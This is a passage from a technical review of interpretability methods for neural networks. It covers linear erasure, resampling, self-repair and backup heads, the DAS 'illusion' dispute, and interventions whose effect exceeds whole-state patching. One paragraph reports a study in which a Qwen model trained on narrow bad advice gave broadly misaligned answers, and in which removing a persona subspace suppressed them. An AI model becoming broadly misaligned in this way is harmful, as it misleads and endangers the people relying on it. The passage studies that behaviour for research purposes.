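| Brackets, Pythia | 98.5% | 42.0% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Brackets, Mamba | 98.7% | 49.2% | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance (50% for parity and about 9% for brackets) before the budget ran out, so the erasure was often incomplete. Jiang therefore treats the measured losses as lower bounds on those that complete erasure would cause. The measured losses also vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

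The bracket results are harder to interpret because deleting random directions also does a lot of damage. In the small transformer, the damage was 0.93 from deleting 100 selected directions and 0.59 from deleting 100 random ones. The contrast is much clearer at 32 directions, 0.83 against 0.04, but deleting that few leaves the erasure far from complete.

In one run of the small Mamba on parity, it took the erasure of 23 directions to bring a fresh probe down to 51.4%, and the network still solved the task as well as before. The network appears not to need the variable, which is puzzling because the deletion was in its last layer. If only a normalisation step and a linear readout follow, as in the larger Mamba, it is hard to see how the readout could succeed where every linear probe fails. Perhaps the normalisation exposes something that the probes can't detect, or the probes weren't fitted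 as well as they could have been. Performance fell much more on average in the other runs of the same network, so this single run is weak evidence.

### What linear erasure leaves behind, and what else it removes

A linear eraser can't remove a variable that no linear probe can read. Suppose a state has two coordinates, each 1 or −1 at random, and the variable is whether they match. We can't predict the variable from either coordinate alone, and no weighted sum separates the two cases. Iterative nullspace projection would stop before deleting anything. But the next layer could compute $|h_1 + h_2|$, which is 2 when the coordinates match and 0 when they don't.

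Jiang tried small neural networks as probes at the main layers, where they did at most 0.75 percentage points better than linear probes. The non-linear part was therefore unimportant in the intact states, but we can't infer from this what was left after erasure. No general method for removing non-linear information exists yet. Jiang cites work from 2022 in which blocking one kind of non-linear probe did not block another.

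Deletion can also remove too much. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers two features, A and B, whose directions are unit vectors $u$ and $v$ with $u^\top v = \rho$. Deleting B's direction leaves $1 - \rho^2$ of the squared length of A's, so with $\rho = 0.8$, 36% remains. If accuracy then collapses, the network may have been using A but not B.

Skewed coordinates would again separate the two, but removing B this way stretches some states by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, or 1.67 in this case. LEACE, a newer erasure method, makes a variable linearly unreadable while changing the states as little as possible. *Hidden not Deleted* points out that this guarantee doesn't cover other tasks that use the same directions.

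Comparing with a random subspace doesn't solve this problem either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that becomes broadly misaligned when trained on narrow bad advice. Removing one subspace throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same rank changed nothing. However, removing the first subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. The random control showed that the choice of subspace mattered, but it didn't reveal this side effect.

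### Random values instead of deletion

We can also resample the part instead of deleting it, as Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) did with Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*. The models had to judge claims against short lists of statements. If one statement is "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" is false, and "John visited PlaceB" can't be determined.

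The causal model first checks whether a statement and the claim describe the same event. If they do, it compares their *polarity*, meaning whether each one affirms or denies the event. DAS found a 64-dimensional part for each of four variables: the polarity of the statement, the polarity of the claim, whether the two agree, and whether the events match. Resampling these parts lowered accuracy by 35 to 64 percentage points more than resampling random subspaces of equal rank.

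A follow-up test shows that the damage comes from the wrong values rather than the disturbance itself. When the two polarity parts came from an unrelated event with the same polarity, the models still gave the correct answer 88 to 97% of the time. When they came from an event with the opposite polarity, the models kept the original answer in at most 11% of cases and gave the answer predicted by the causal model in 77 to 95%.

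This is strong evidence that the parts carry polarity and that the models use them, but weaker evidence that the remainder has no copy. Take $h = (y, y)$ again, and suppose the network answers with the sign of $2h_1 + h_2$. If we delete $h_1$, the score is $y$ and every answer is right, so $h_2$ is sufficient by itself. If we resample $h_1$, half of the inputs get the wrong value. Their score is $-2y + y = -y$, so accuracy falls to 50% because the wrong value in $h_1$ outweighs the right one in $h_2$.

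Replacing the part with a neutral value avoids this conflict. Doan and colleagues also set the part for polarity agreement to zero, using natural sentences from an existing dataset. The contrast between the models' responses to different polarities fell by 81% in Phi-4 Mini and 56% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 3% and 2% for a random subspace. But a weaker contrast doesn't necessarily change the answer. In the example, deleting $h_1$ cuts the score by two thirds, from $3y$ to $y$, without changing any answer.

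### Copies that the network doesn't use

If a refitted probe finds a copy in the remainder, later layers may still ignore it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to find digits in other number bases. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a position $D$, the model has to output

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For 255 in base 16 and position 1, we divide 255 by 16, round down to 15, and take the remainder when 15 is divided by 16, which is 15. The models were right 99.8% of the time on combinations of number and base that they hadn't seen in training.

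The formula suggests that the model computes $B^D$, then the quotient $N/B^D$, and then the answer. Linear probes seemed to confirm this. At the token that states $D$, they explained essentially all the variance in $B^D$ and 96% of the variance in the quotient. But some of these quantities were also quite easy to read from untrained networks, which is a reason to be cautious about the probe results.

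Darade and Thorat then replaced everything that the answer positions read from this token, at every layer, with what they would have read on another input. If the other input differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, the answer never changed. If it differed only in $D$, the model gave the other input's answer 99.8% of the time. A quotient depends on all three numbers, so the answer positions can't have been using the quotient from this token, only $D$.

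The swap covers only one route, so the model could have combined the three numbers elsewhere. To check, the researchers searched for a small set of attention connections sufficient for the task. With about a fifth of the connections, the models still scored 93.4%. In these circuits, $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the answer positions by mostly separate routes and were combined only there. An experimenter who deleted the quotient's direction and saw no damage would have been right that the model doesn't use it there, but the deletion alone couldn't have shown this.

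### Self-repair

Even deleting a part completely can do little damage, because later components sometimes compensate, which is called *self-repair*. The first reports came from the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where deleting the attention heads that copy the name had little effect because other "backup" heads then did more of the copying.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same thing in whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed factual statements. They compared each layer's *direct effect* with its *total effect*. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the model's top token. The total effect is how much that score changes when we replace the layer's output and rerun all later layers on the changed input.

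The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input. After one attention layer was deleted, a later one often contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

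*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies individual attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but deleting it lowers the score by only 0.2, the paper counts the other 0.3 as self-repair. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

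Some of this compensation happens without backups. Deleting a head usually shortens the state vector, so the final normalisation scales up what remains. By a rough estimate, this rescaling alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Another cause is *erasure*. Suppose one component adds $x$ to a score and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Deleting the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$, even though no other component has replaced it.

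Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair may be of this second kind. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. Instead of only deleting this signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer), and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed:

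$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the signal is neutral, and $\gamma$ is its response to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues found roughly straight lines, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure would stay flat at first and then rise. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, meaning the direction opposes the signal even without an intervention. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well.

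They call such a direction a *counterweight*. A counterweight doesn't need a copy of the variable, because it reads the signal that the experimenter is changing. So when a deletion does less damage than expected, the remainder may not contain a copy. The evidence comes from one task, and from directions chosen because they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical.

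### A second working copy or a backup

Suppose we delete the part, the network still works, and we find a copy in the remainder. The network may use both copies all the time, in which case the part was not the whole mechanism. Or the copy may be a backup that the network doesn't normally use. In that case, the part may be the whole mechanism in normal operation, and the remainder may have no effect while the part is intact.

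Two toy networks with $h = (y, y)$ show how to distinguish these cases. Both have a component that reads $h_1$ and another that reads $h_2$, and they answer with the sign of the total. In the first network, each component outputs the coordinate it reads. In the second, the first component outputs $2h_1$, and the other outputs nothing unless $h_1$ is zero, when it outputs $h_2$. Their scores are:

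| Intervention | Two working copies | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2y$ | $2y$ |
| Delete $h_1$ | $y$ | $y$ |
| Delete $h_2$ | $y$ | $2y$ |
| Delete both | 0 | 0 |
| Delete $h_1$ and hold the second component at its normal output | $y$ | 0 |

Deleting $h_1$ gives the same result in both networks, and so does deleting both coordinates, as a complete erasure would. To tell them apart, we have to delete the copy alone and look at the score, because the answer stays right in both networks. If the score falls, the network was using the copy. If it doesn't, we delete the copy again with the part already deleted, to see whether the copy matters then. The last row checks that the second component's response keeps the answer right.

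Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ran this experiment on the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. They measured the effect of deleting each attention head twice, once with the three main name-copying heads present and once with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. The ranking separated the eight known backup heads from the others with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component until the main component is removed.

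Removing the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the experimenters also held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57, so the response of these heads was compensating for part of the removal. Because the backup heads already contributed 0.57 before the removal, an explanation of even the intact circuit is slightly incomplete if it leaves them out.

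Holding a component at its normal output can't distinguish a backup from a counterweight, because the score falls in both cases. A counterweight held in place keeps subtracting from a signal that is no longer there. To separate them, we have to weaken the part gradually, as Ahmad and colleagues did, and see whether the response follows a straight line. Of the ten heads they tested in the name-completion circuit, seven responded this way, all as counterweights. Gong and colleagues likewise saw the backup response grow steadily as they removed more of the main heads. "Backup" may therefore be a misleading name for some of these heads, since they always respond to the strength of the signal.

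*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. The backup heads contributed more with each removal. At the same time, the heads that normally suppress copying became weaker, and by the tenth removal they had almost stopped suppressing it. Blocking only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to selected later heads did not produce the same backup response, so an experimenter who cuts one path at a time could miss the backups.

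## When the intervention produces the effect, not the network

Copying a part from another run can give the predicted answer even when the network wasn't using that part. The swap can change the answer by pushing the activations along directions that the network doesn't normally use.

### Disconnected and dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how two directions that do nothing separately can have a large effect together. The first is *disconnected*. It varies with the input, but no later component reads it, so it is inert, meaning that changing it never changes the output. The second is *dormant*. Later components read it, but it has almost the same value on every input in the task. It is swap-invariant, because swapping it between inputs does nothing, but it is not inert, because an unusual value would change the output.

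The base and source states differ along the diagonal between the disconnected and dormant directions because they differ in the disconnected direction. The swap adds a multiple of the diagonal to the base state, which also moves the state along the dormant direction. This changes what later components read, even though no component reads the original difference between the states.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ through three hidden units:

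$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries $x$ to the output. Suppose $x$ is 1 in the base input and 5 in the source input. Copying $h_3$ from the source run into the base run gives the state (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Copying $h_1$ gives (5, 0, 1), so the output stays at 1. Copying $h_2$ changes nothing, because $h_2$ is 0 in both runs.

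The diagonal between the first two units is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The source state minus the base state is (4, 0, 4), and its component along the diagonal is (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the base state gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output even though $h_3$ still holds the base's value. The same happens for every pair of inputs.

If we copy $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, the output stays at 1, although the plane they span contains the diagonal. So copying a single direction can have an effect that copying a larger subspace containing it does not have.

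The diagonal also passes the other tests that researchers use on a part and its remainder. Suppose $x$ averages 0 over the inputs. These are the outputs for the same base and source:

| Intervention | Part is $h_3$ | Part is the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the part from the source | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the remainder from the source | 1 | 1 |
| Keep the part, fix the remainder at its average | 1 | 1 |
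| Fix the part at its average, keep the remainder | 0 | 0 |

By these tests, each part controls the output and is both sufficient and necessary, and swapping its remainder doesn't change the output. When the part is the diagonal, the remainder contains $h_3$, the unit that carries $x$. Swapping this remainder has no effect only because the change in $h_3$ raises the output by 4 and the change in $h_2$ lowers it by 4. The only visible difference between the parts is that every intervention on the diagonal gives $h_2$ a value that no input produces, an example of the unnatural states that Grant and colleagues warn about.

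### A learned direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the name-completion task, where GPT-2 small has to finish a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. Earlier work on the circuit for this task had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between the two groups, and the earlier work had found no significant role for it.

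Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the position signal in this MLP's hidden neurons and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. Each swap was between two sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, so a successful swap should make the model prefer the wrong name.

They measured how much each swap reduced the *logit difference*, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. This difference normally averages about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. A reduction of 100% would make the two names equally likely, and a negative reduction means the swap made the right name even more likely relative to the wrong one.

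The hidden layer of the MLP also allows a more direct check. A matrix compresses the values of its 3,072 neurons into the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer are disconnected. The *decomposition test* splits the learned direction into a component inside this disconnected space and a connected component at right angles to it, then swaps along each one separately. If the effect comes from combining a disconnected direction with a dormant one, most of it should disappear when we swap only the connected component.

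The residual stream has no such matrix, because every direction in it is read by some later component. As a stand-in for the connected space, Makelov and colleagues used the 192 dimensions that the three main name-copying heads read.

| What was swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected component | 13.5% | 0.2% |
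| Its disconnected component | 0% | 0.0% |
| All of the MLP's hidden neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected component | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, the learned direction cut the logit difference by almost half, while copying every neuron slightly increased it. Removing the direction's disconnected component eliminated most of the effect in the MLP but made little difference in the residual stream. The residual direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of the name-copying heads, compared with about 0.03 for a random direction. Makelov and colleagues therefore count the residual direction as a success and the MLP direction as an illusion.

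They expect many MLPs to contain such directions. An MLP's hidden neurons usually preserve a lot of information about its input, including information the MLP doesn't use, and some of it will lie along disconnected directions. The output matrix can write in any direction of the residual stream, so some combination of neurons would imitate the signal if activated. To test this, they made the swap in an MLP with random weights and added only the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than the one in the original MLP. The original effect is therefore weak evidence that the MLP learned anything about the position of names.

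A similar mechanism may explain why a fact can be edited in layers that don't seem to store it. ROME edits a single fact in a language model by slightly changing the output matrix of one MLP, and earlier work found that it succeeds even in such layers. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the edit is close to an intervention along one direction of the hidden neurons. This intervention had almost no effect without its disconnected component. ROME can therefore change a fact by opening a new route through a layer, so its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

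### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such effects exist but object to calling them illusions. They argue that the decomposition test can reject good directions and that the evidence from real models is weak.

Wu and colleagues' first example is the three-unit network's $h_3$, which everyone agrees carries $x$. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the connected component of any direction is a multiple of that vector. For $h_3$, it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they use this short vector for the swap, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. The connected component produces only 20% of the effect, so the test would classify even $h_3$ as an illusion.

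However, this result depends on the length of the vector. Swapping along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. If we stretch (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the output rises to 5 and $h_3$ passes the test. Wu and colleagues mistakenly say in a footnote that stretching the vector would make the loss even larger.

Even after the correction, the test isn't useful in this network, because the diagonal then passes too. The connected components of $h_3$ and the diagonal lie along the same line, so stretching makes them the same vector. An MLP with 768 output dimensions doesn't have this problem, so the example is weak evidence about the result in GPT-2.

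Wu and colleagues also argue more generally, without relying on this calculation, that nothing keeps a network's states from varying along directions that later weights ignore. Even a direction that faithfully represents a variable may therefore have a disconnected component. Finding such a component isn't enough to reject the direction, and the size of the loss matters.

They also question the GPT-2 result. The swap along the MLP direction produced the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, in a model that gets about 92% of these sentences right. They read this as a failure to find the variable. They reproduced the main pattern, with an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They also point out that the relative reduction in logit difference can be large even when the probabilities barely change. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit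 difference falls by about 50%.

The arithmetic in this last objection is correct, but the objection doesn't apply to this experiment. The normal logit difference is 3.5, so a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds in favour of the right name from roughly 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the position signal, so we shouldn't expect one component to reverse the answer. The MLP direction doesn't control the answer, but it has a substantial effect on it, and the MLP as a whole does not.

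Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about a second experiment. In it, Makelov and colleagues changed facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, training a separate direction for each pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. A causal model that returns the source's answer would fit such a result perfectly, and there is no reason to expect the direction to work for other facts.

### What remains in dispute

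The two groups mostly agree about what happens when someone swaps the MLP direction. They disagree about whether the direction was already part of the network's computation. The three-unit network shows why this is hard to settle. Instead of $h_1$ and $h_2$, we can describe it with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The output is then

$$x - x + x$$

The sum contributes $x$, the difference contributes $-x$, and $h_3$ contributes $x$, so none of these coordinates is dormant. The network has three copies of the input, two of which cancel, and the swap along the diagonal changes only one of those two. Both descriptions give the same output for every possible state, so no experiment on this hidden layer can distinguish them.

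Wu and colleagues would count well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might contain two position signals that cancel, but consider this unlikely because nearly exact cancellation would have to occur in many MLPs, and because the experiment with random weights produced the same effect without any training that could have created the signals. They also argue that heads and MLPs do different jobs, so we shouldn't freely mix their activations to make a direction look natural. That is a reasonable assumption about transformers, but the causal abstraction framework doesn't include it.

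I think the random-weight result favours the view of Makelov and colleagues in this case. But copying all the MLP's neurons, which transfers everything it computes, did not move the answer towards the source's. So whether the MLP contains no position signal or two that cancel, its net contribution to that signal is normally close to zero or slightly in the other direction.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

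Makelov and colleagues treated the residual direction as a success, but it too had a larger effect than patching the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%. In November 2026, *Whose Effect Is It?* explained when this happens. Let $z$ be the log-odds of the source's answer against the base's answer, and let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the change that whole-state patching makes. If $w$ is the gradient of $z$ with respect to the state, a small change $v$ in the state changes $z$ by approximately $w^\top v$.

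Whole-state patching changes the state by $\Delta$. Swapping the part changes it by $UU^\top\Delta$, and swapping the remainder changes it by $(I - UU^\top)\Delta$. These two changes add up to $\Delta$, so their effects add up too:

$$\underbrace{w^\top \Delta}_{\text{whole}} = \underbrace{w^\top UU^\top \Delta}_{\text{part}} + \underbrace{w^\top (I - UU^\top)\Delta}_{\text{remainder}}$$

To first order, treating the later layers as linear near these states, the effect of swapping the whole state is the sum of the effects of swapping the part and swapping the remainder. Swapping the part therefore has a larger effect than swapping the whole exactly when swapping the remainder moves the output back towards the base input's answer. This applies to any split into perpendicular subspaces, however the experimenter found them.

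For a single pair of inputs and a part with one direction, we can work out the largest possible effect. Swapping along a unit vector $d$ changes $z$ by

$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

The second factor is how far the swap moves the state, and the first is how strongly the output responds to movement in that direction. Let $\theta$ be the angle between $\Delta$ and $w$, and suppose $d$ lies between them, at an angle $\varphi$ from $\Delta$. Then

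$$e(d) = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert \cos\varphi\,\cos(\theta - \varphi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\big[\cos\theta + \cos(2\varphi - \theta)\big]$$

This is largest when $\varphi = \theta/2$, so the best direction lies halfway between the change in the state and the direction that the output responds to. The effect of the whole state is $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\theta$. If this is positive, dividing the maximum by it gives

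$$\frac{\text{best direction}}{\text{whole state}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

Take $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, which are 45 degrees apart. Whole-state patching changes $z$ by 1. The best direction is at 22.5 degrees, or (0.924, 0.383). Swapping along it changes the state by (0.854, 0.354) and $z$ by the sum of these components, 1.207 (the rounded components add to 1.208). The remainder changes the state by (0.146, −0.354) and $z$ by −0.207.

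The input never changes the second coordinate, but the swap moves it by 0.354 because the chosen direction is tilted. The remainder moves it back by the same amount. The remainder's effect of −0.207 is therefore not evidence of a separate mechanism in the network that opposes the answer. If we choose (1, 0) as the part instead, its effect is exactly 1 and the remainder's is zero.

With $w = (0, 1)$, the two vectors are at right angles. The input changes only the first coordinate and the output depends only on the second, so whole-state patching has no effect. Patching along the best direction, halfway between the two vectors, still has an effect of 0.5. This direction combines a disconnected and a dormant direction, as Makelov and colleagues described.

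The possible excess grows quickly with the angle. The ratio is 1.5 at 60 degrees and about 3.4 at 80. We should expect large angles in a space with thousands of dimensions, because two sentences differ in many ways that don't affect the choice between two particular answers.

### The final state

*Whose Effect Is It?* first tests this on the final state, the output of the last layer at the last token. Only a normalisation step and the map to token scores come after it, so copying the source's whole final state into the base run gives exactly the source's answer. The effect of copying it therefore equals the *total effect* of replacing the base input with the source input. The tests cover fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and 90 tasks including grammar, sentiment, facts and name completion.

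The search has to find one direction for all the pairs in a task. If the output responds to nearly the same direction in every pair, as it does when all pairs contrast the same two answers, the formula above still applies to the average change. The median angle in such tasks was 79.7 degrees, and the formula then gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the total effect. The angle, computed before any DAS training, predicted the maximum the researchers found with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6%, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma-2, which limits its final scores in a way that makes the linear approximation less accurate.

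In 1,124 of the 1,168 model-task combinations, at least one direction had an effect reliably above the total effect. DAS with its usual cross-entropy loss exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of these. The median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect.

The researchers then trained DAS from the same starting directions with a different loss, the squared difference between the effect of the swap and the total effect for that pair. With this loss, the effect of the swap differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0%. The network, the site and the inputs were the same, so the excess came from the loss. Cross-entropy rewards a higher probability for the source's answer until the model is nearly certain of it, while the squared error penalises going past the total effect.

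Most of the exceptions fit this explanation. In 27 of the 28 combinations where cross-entropy did not exceed the total effect, the base's answer was always "ever", to which the models gave a probability well under 1%. Most of the possible excess would have come from making "ever" even less likely, which cross-entropy gives almost no reward for.

The excess remains on new inputs. In name completion with two names, the effect of the DAS intervention exceeded the total effect on held-out sentence templates in all 13 models tested. A held-out test can detect a direction that works only on the training examples, but a direction can exceed the total effect in the same way on every input.

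A second feature in the input could also make the DAS effect exceed the total effect. For example, if the source sentence has a plural subject and a different noun, the noun might counteract the change in number and reduce the effect of the whole state. The researchers therefore built pairs that differed only in number, and DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 combinations of model and task.

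The result doesn't hold for name completion with twenty names. That task contrasts more than forty pairs of names, and no single direction can work for all of them. The best direction produced less than the total effect in every model, while DAS with 16 or more dimensions exceeded the total effect in every case. A one-dimensional search can therefore miss an excess that appears in a larger subspace.

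### Inside the network

At earlier layers, whole-state patching at one position transfers only what that position contributes, so the researchers had to measure its effect separately at each site. A site is the last token of one region of the sentence, such as the subject, at one layer. Across six models with up to about a billion parameters, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input could reach. The median excess at those sites was 14% of the total effect.

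Copying a state alone could make a site look less important than it is. Suppose a model calls a film terrible only if both the adjective and the verb are negative. Copying just one of them from a negative review would do nothing, even though the model uses both. The *route test* allows for this:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the site alone. Then measure how much it adds when the experimenter also copies the state of one other region in the same layer. Use training pairs to choose the setting with the largest effect, and measure that setting again on test pairs.
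2. Measure the effect of the learned direction at the site.
3. If the whole state has an effect reliably above zero, the site is on the network's route. Divide the effect of the direction by that of the whole state to see whether there is an excess.
4. If the whole state has no such effect, but the direction has one that is reliably above both zero and the effect of the whole state, the site is *off-route* for that direction.
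5. If neither has a reliable effect, the test gives no evidence that the network uses the site.

The researchers also repeat the swap with *frozen attention*. Every later attention head keeps its attention weights from the base run, so the swap can change what the heads copy but not which positions they copy from.

Two sentence templates show the possible outcomes in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first is a film review. The base might be "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the source replaces "sweet" and "cherished" with negative words. The second template describes hearing a doctor use a particular word and ends with "I felt very". Effects are shares of the total effect:

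| Site | Direction | Whole state | Direction's effect removed by freezing attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 3% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 89% |
| Final state | 2.98 | 1.00 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | 88% |
| "very", layer 12 (second template) | 0.49 | About 0 | 12% |

At "sweet", the direction has a smaller effect than the whole state. At "cherished", the network passes on about a tenth of the total effect, but someone who looked only at DAS would think the site carried most of it. The last two sites are off-route.

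Across the six models, DAS was off-route at 4,300 sites. Most of its effects at these sites were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect, but one in ten was above 43%. An imprecise estimate of the whole state's contribution can't explain these effects, because the upper end of the confidence interval for that contribution was typically 0.1% of the total effect.

### How a swap can redirect attention

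The sum rule explains an excess when later layers respond roughly linearly, but attention is another source of excess. An attention head at the last token scores every earlier position and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head copies little from a position with a low weight, whatever that position's state contains, but a swap that raises the position's score enough will make the head copy much more from it.

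Suppose a position's attention weight is 0.01 and the scores of the other positions don't change. Its score would have to rise by about 4.6 to bring the weight to one half. A rise of 2 brings the weight only to about 0.07, so the effect on the output can be small at first and then increase sharply.

The same geometry determines how far a swap can raise the score. Let $a$ be the direction in which the score increases fastest. Whole-state patching changes the score by about $a^\top\Delta$, and the best single direction changes it by

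$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(a^\top\Delta + \lVert a\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big)$$

If $a$ and $\Delta$ are at right angles, copying the whole state does not change the score, but copying only the component along a direction halfway between $a$ and $\Delta$ can raise it a lot.

Freezing attention removed 58% of the total excess over whole-state patching and 75% of the total effect at off-route sites. Whole-state patching itself kept 90% of its effect when attention was frozen. Freezing attention therefore removes much of what the learned directions add, rather than simply suppressing every intervention.

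The formula is only a partial explanation. It describes the first layer that reads the swapped state, but in the film review, the main rise in attention to "cherished" came in a later layer. It also predicted where attention would matter no better than simpler measures did. At 4,894 sites, DAS exceeded the largest effect that the linear approximation allows, and freezing attention removed 85% of DAS's effect there.

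Changing the loss reduced the excess inside the network as well, provided the target was right. When the researchers used squared error to train the direction to match the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, its effect ended close to that target. When they trained it to match the total effect instead, it overshot the whole-state effect almost as much as it did with cross-entropy, because most sites carry only a fraction of the total effect.

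Swapping a single direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state, even when the direction wasn't trained. Outside the name-completion tasks, the difference of means had 88% of the summed effect of whole-state patching, and the average gradient had 93%. The direction halfway between these two had 211%. The excess depends on which direction the experimenter swaps, and cross-entropy training tends to find directions that produce it.

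### Consequences for published scores

CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, ranks methods by how much their swaps change the log-odds. DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching. When the researchers rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models, essentially all of this lead came from DAS producing larger effects than whole-state patching at the same sites. The ranking therefore shows that DAS finds the most influential directions, not that it finds the variable most accurately.

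A score above 100% isn't always reliable evidence of an excess effect. An earlier study reported that a single direction for sentiment achieved 109.8% of the effect of replacing the input. Repeating that experiment gave 114.7%, but with a confidence band from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction's effect may be no larger than that of replacing the input.

IIA can miss the difference because it counts only whether the answer changed. Suppose copying the whole state makes the source's answer three times as likely as the base's, and intervening on a learned direction makes it a thousand times as likely. Both count as one correct answer. At 322 sites inside the networks, DAS raised the log-odds significantly more than copying the whole state did, even though both methods got every test pair right. Reporting log-odds as well as IIA would show the difference.

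### What an excess implies about the remainder

An excess is direct evidence against an inert remainder, even without the linear approximation. Swapping the part gives a state with the source's part and the base's remainder, while whole-state patching gives one with the source's part and remainder. These states differ only in the remainder, so they would produce the same output if the remainder were inert. Any difference between their effects, whether an excess or a shortfall, shows that the remainder matters at that site.

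It also shows that the remainder isn't swap-invariant, because both of the remainder's values come from inputs in the study. So at the final state, nearly every direction that DAS found with cross-entropy left a remainder that affects the log-odds. The remainder may still be irrelevant to which answer the model gives.

So that particular remainder can't be called inert, but another choice of axes may give a different result. In the example with $w = (1, 1)$, we could choose the direction of $w$ as the part. Its effect is exactly 1, and moving the state at right angles to $w$ never changes $z$, so the remainder is inert. If we choose $\Delta$ as the part, the effect is also 1, but the remainder is only dormant. The direction that changes the output most is neither of these, so a search that rewards the largest effect will tend to leave relevant information in the remainder even when a cleaner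 split exists.

Finding no excess proves much less. In the three-unit network, swapping the diagonal has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state, even though the remainder contains two contributions that cancel. The averages can also be equal when some pairs show an excess and others a shortfall, so it is better to compare the effects pair by pair.

### Limits of whole-state patching as a reference

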